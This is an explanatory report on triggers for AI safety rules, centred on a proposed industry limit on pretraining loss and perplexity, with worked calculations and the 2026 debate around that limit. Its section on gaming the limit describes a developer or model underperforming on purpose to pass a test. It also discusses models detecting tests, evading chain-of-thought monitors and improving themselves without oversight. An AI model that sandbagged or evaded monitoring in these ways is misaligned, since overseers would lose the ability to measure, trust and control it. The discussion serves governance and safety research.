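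The evidence doesn't favor one of these models strongly enough to rely on it alone, and the triggers can be used together. A compute threshold can determine which developers have to test at all, and a general index which of them have to test more. Test results on specific dangers, together with how much access and autonomy people give the system, are the best available basis for requiring expensive safeguards.

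## A worked case: limiting AI development by pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another kind of trigger. AI companies would agree on limits to **pretraining loss**, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and would not go below each limit until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. Unlike training compute, loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. A company can measure it during training and stop a run before it reaches the limit, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities need a finished model.

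### Calculating loss and perplexity

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and use reinforcement learning to reward it for outputs that score well. Pretraining loss describes the model before these later stages.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how researchers calculate pretraining loss. They take a text and look up the probability the model gave to each token that came next. They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. Here is an invented example with two models and four tokens.

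| Token | Model A's probability | Model A's loss | Model B's probability | Model B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| **Average** | | **0.95** | | **0.78** |

**Perplexity** is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is about 2.6 for model A and 2.2 for model B. On average, model A is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.6 equally likely tokens. All of model B's advantage comes from one difficult token, which the average doesn't show.

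A model that predicts data well can also compress it well, because data it assigns a higher probability takes fewer bits to encode. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to about 1.43 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 1.10.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data. To support this, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked this loss privately since at least 2019, and it tested these models on internal code that it kept out of their training.

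The post links particular losses to new abilities. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists these links as follows. The perplexities are calculated from the losses.

| Loss | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
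| 0.76 | 2.14 | Solving one long-standing open problem in mathematics after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

For the last row, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" but does not know what they will be, and warns that nobody may be testing for them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's reasoning: "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression". Pachocki also expects that as loss falls, current methods of checking a model's behavior will work less well and models will notice more often that they are being tested. AI may also help produce a rush of basic advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

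Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them, and to set "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Each limit would hold until the industry reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which search a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The post does not say where the first limit should be, and several OpenAI employees said afterwards that the company was not making a specific proposal. The obvious candidate is the window from 0.68 to 0.70.

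*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of the proposal. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they do not correspond to tests a developer can use to decide what to do, they do not reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

### The bend in February 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for the evaluator METR, fitting two straight lines with a bend between them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). At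 least seven of the 13 models came out before the bend, and the fit leaves out the unreleased model, so the steeper line probably rests on five models or fewer.

The rate of progress changes at the bend, but ability does not jump. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.013 a month, so a company that released a model every month would see a series of small steps. The sevenfold change in the rate would mean that ability is growing seven times as fast only if equal falls in loss always brought equal gains in ability.

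METR expected measures of capability to bend too, since loss probably reflects some aspects of intelligence. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index did. On December 5, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. They think models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning. Both indexes allow long output, so models can score higher by using it better, even if loss hardly changes.

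Suppose better prediction adds 2 points to a company's index score one year and 8 the next, while better use of long reasoning adds 8 and then 2. The index rises by 10 points both years, so it shows no bend even though the loss curve bends sharply. OpenAI's history roughly fits this pattern. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with nearly the same loss. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024, in the middle of that flat period.

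In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) prefers a more mundane explanation for the bend and faults METR for leaving it out. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model code-named Spud, released around March 2026, and used its spare computing power for a few larger training runs. If this is right, loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

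Anthropic's curve gives this explanation some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the curve bends less than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic would then have had less to catch up on. But both curves could also bend because AI is speeding up research at each company, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

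The bend could also be partly a measurement error, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would raise the loss and hide some of the progress in 2023 and 2024. The earlier slope would then be too flat and the ratio of 7.1 too high. But this can't explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026, unless the tokenizer changed again. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artifact but thinks it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small.

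Bends also appear at different times for different companies and measures. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on the capability index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four metrics, a set of unusual programming tasks that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. A trigger based on a bend would therefore have fired at different times, or never, depending on the measure.

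### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning.

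Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
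| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index. On a benchmark halfway between them in difficulty, with the slope of 0.1 used in earlier examples, GPT-4o would score 25 percent and o3 75 percent. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

A loss limit of 0.89 on these models would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Ability depends on at least one thing besides pretraining loss, and by late 2024 its effect was large. GPT-4.5, which lacked o3's training in reasoning, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss that was 0.028 lower. If that ratio held generally, o3's 22-point gain over GPT-4o would correspond to a fall in loss of about 0.06, roughly the distance from 0.76 to the top of Pachocki's window. The ratio comes from only two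 models, so this is just an indication of how large the gains outside pretraining can be.

Anthropic compiled the index itself, and the scores include a competitor's models. Benchmarks with clear right answers also favor models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning, and GPT-4.5 may have had strengths that these benchmarks missed. But the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large for these problems to explain, and Pachocki had already conceded that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity.

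Pachocki treats later techniques as ways of bringing out abilities that pretraining has created, so the argument holds only if a lower loss makes later training more productive. Comparing GPT-4o, o1 and o3 can't test this, because their losses were almost the same. A better experiment would give the same reinforcement learning to several base models with different losses and measure how much each one improved. If the models with lower losses improved much more, a limit on loss would also limit what developers could achieve afterwards.

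### Comparing losses between companies

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves but not their heights, because the two companies measured loss on different code. A loss limit that applies to both companies would therefore require them to report loss on the same scale.

Differences between tokenizers are the easier problem. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 760. If one company's tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's divides it into 1,200, the losses per token are 0.76 and 0.63, and the second is below Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead fixes this. If the file has 4,000 characters,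 both models have a loss of 0.19 per character.

Agreeing on the text is harder, although Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily. The dataset would have to stay secret, since a company could train on it by accident or on purpose. A model trained mostly on code will also predict code better than one trained mostly on prose. OpenAI's code probably resembles code its models have seen, so a competitor's model could do worse on it without being less capable. A fair dataset would need several kinds of text, and someone would have to decide how much each one counts, as with the ten domains of the AGI Score.

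### Whether anything breaks at 0.68 to 0.70

No published evidence shows a jump in ability inside the proposed window. Pachocki extrapolates from earlier milestones, which he chose after seeing what the models could do. Putting four labels on a falling curve doesn't show that the curve has steps or that a fifth milestone will follow. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

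The window contains 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. At this loss, perplexity is 2 and each token takes an average of one bit to store. A different tokenizer would give the same model a different loss, so this value is not a natural boundary.

Du and colleagues (2024) found evidence in smaller models that some abilities start at a particular loss. Developers can locate such a threshold only by training models on both sides of it, which the limit is meant to prevent. Average loss is also a poor indicator of abrupt changes, since it barely reflected the one that Olsson and colleagues found in models' use of context.

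The case for a limit at 0.70 is therefore that developers have to stop somewhere before models become too hard to monitor. This can be a good reason, as it is for a legal alcohol limit, but it would support 0.72 equally well.

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. If the minimum for OpenAI's code is 0.60, reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable error. If the minimum is 0.30, the same reduction removes 17 percent. 杨 reports Pachocki's warning that tiny reductions could bring large gains in intelligence as loss approaches the minimum. Equal reductions in loss may therefore bring very different gains in ability, which makes it hard to space later limits sensibly.

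### The size of the error

The window is only 0.02 wide, so a limit there needs precise measurements. Suppose the losses of individual tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5. If tokens were independent, a test with 10,000 of them would have a standard error of 1.5/√10,000, or 0.015. With a million tokens, it would be 0.0015. Tokens in the same program are related, so a real test would need more text to be as precise. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as a false alarm, developers should stop training when the measured loss is 1.28 standard errors above the limit. For a limit of 0.70, that is 0.719 with the smaller test and 0.702 with the larger one.

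Random error is easy to reduce by adding text to the test set, and comparisons between models are more precise than the losses themselves because every model is tested on the same text. Changing the test set is a bigger risk. If a new set is 5 percent easier to predict, a model with a loss of 0.72 on the old set will have a loss of about 0.68 on the new one and appear to have crossed the whole window.

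The forecast of when models will reach the window is much less certain. At METR's main estimate of 0.156 a year, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five months. If the old rate was 0.022 a year and the new one is 4 to 10 times as fast, it takes three to eight months. If progress falls back to the old rate, it takes almost three years. Developers designing monitoring tools for the first limit could therefore have anywhere from a few months to almost three years.

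### Gaming a limit

A company that wants to comply with a limit on loss has a reason to make its model look worse at prediction. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model could avoid using the letter Z. It would then give the letter a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite.

Anyone would notice that, but a smaller distortion can have a large effect. Suppose a developer trains a model to give a probability of 0.0001, instead of its normal 0.5, to some tokens that make up 1 percent of the test. The loss on each of those tokens rises from 0.69 to 9.21, which adds about 0.085 to the average. If the model's true loss were 0.68, its loss would then measure about 0.765. It would appear not to have reached Pachocki's last milestone, though it might be almost as useful as before.

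Some changes would be hard to classify because a developer might have honest reasons to switch to a training method that does not aim at predicting the next token, or to use data that happens to worsen the measured loss. According to oaoage's summary, the second drawback on Kaplan's list is that companies can shift the figure through their training set-up and the format of the evaluation.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give any model that looks suspicious a little extra training to see whether its loss suddenly improves. The extra training can also expose a model that deliberately underperforms on a test. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, which is probably right for honest mistakes and minor pressure. But enforcing the limit requires access to a company's code and data, and the two OpenAI essays on it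 name no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, did write in the second essay that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

### Whether the limit would prevent the danger

Kaplan says the aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) without human oversight. Pretraining loss is only indirectly connected to that danger. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even smarter systems without breaking the limit.

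The limit could even make this more likely. Kaplan's third drawback is that companies would respond by scaling up reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can teach a model to get a high score in ways its developers didn't intend. The limit would add to companies' incentive to expand this kind of training, but they already have strong reasons to do so without it. The shift is more a reason to restrict both stages of training than to leave pretraining unrestricted.

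Better algorithms would also accumulate during a pause. Suppose researchers keep finding improvements that would lower loss by 0.10 a year, and a limit holds for 18 months. When the limit ends, the first company to use all the improvements could lower its loss by 0.15 in a single training run, with no intermediate models to test safeguards on. A company that broke the agreement, or stole the methods, could do this earlier. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit algorithmic research too. But they favor Pachocki's limit even in its simple form, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the delay gives people time and an imperfect standard can be improved.

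Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would at least reflect gains in training efficiency. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic cofounder, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. Efficiency gains made these models possible, and some were among the most capable in the world, but a limit at the compute threshold that California and New York use would have missed them.

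Kaplan proposes measuring overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than relying on a single measure. Anthropic would share this data with OpenAI and others, and Kaplan also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Evasion and research speedup are much more directly related to the danger than loss is, but they are harder to measure precisely. A model that can evade monitoring may hide that ability from a test, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration had a wide margin of error. Loss could still be an early signal to run those tests, since developers can measure it before a model has learned to act as an assistant.

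A limit also needs a rule for when it ends. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" doesn't specify how well the successor must work. Developers could require it to catch at least 99 percent of deliberate sabotage attempts in tests by an outside team. That threshold is also a cut score. A monitor that caught all of 100 independent attempts could still have a true miss rate of almost 3 percent, and models that detect the test could behave better during it than in real use.
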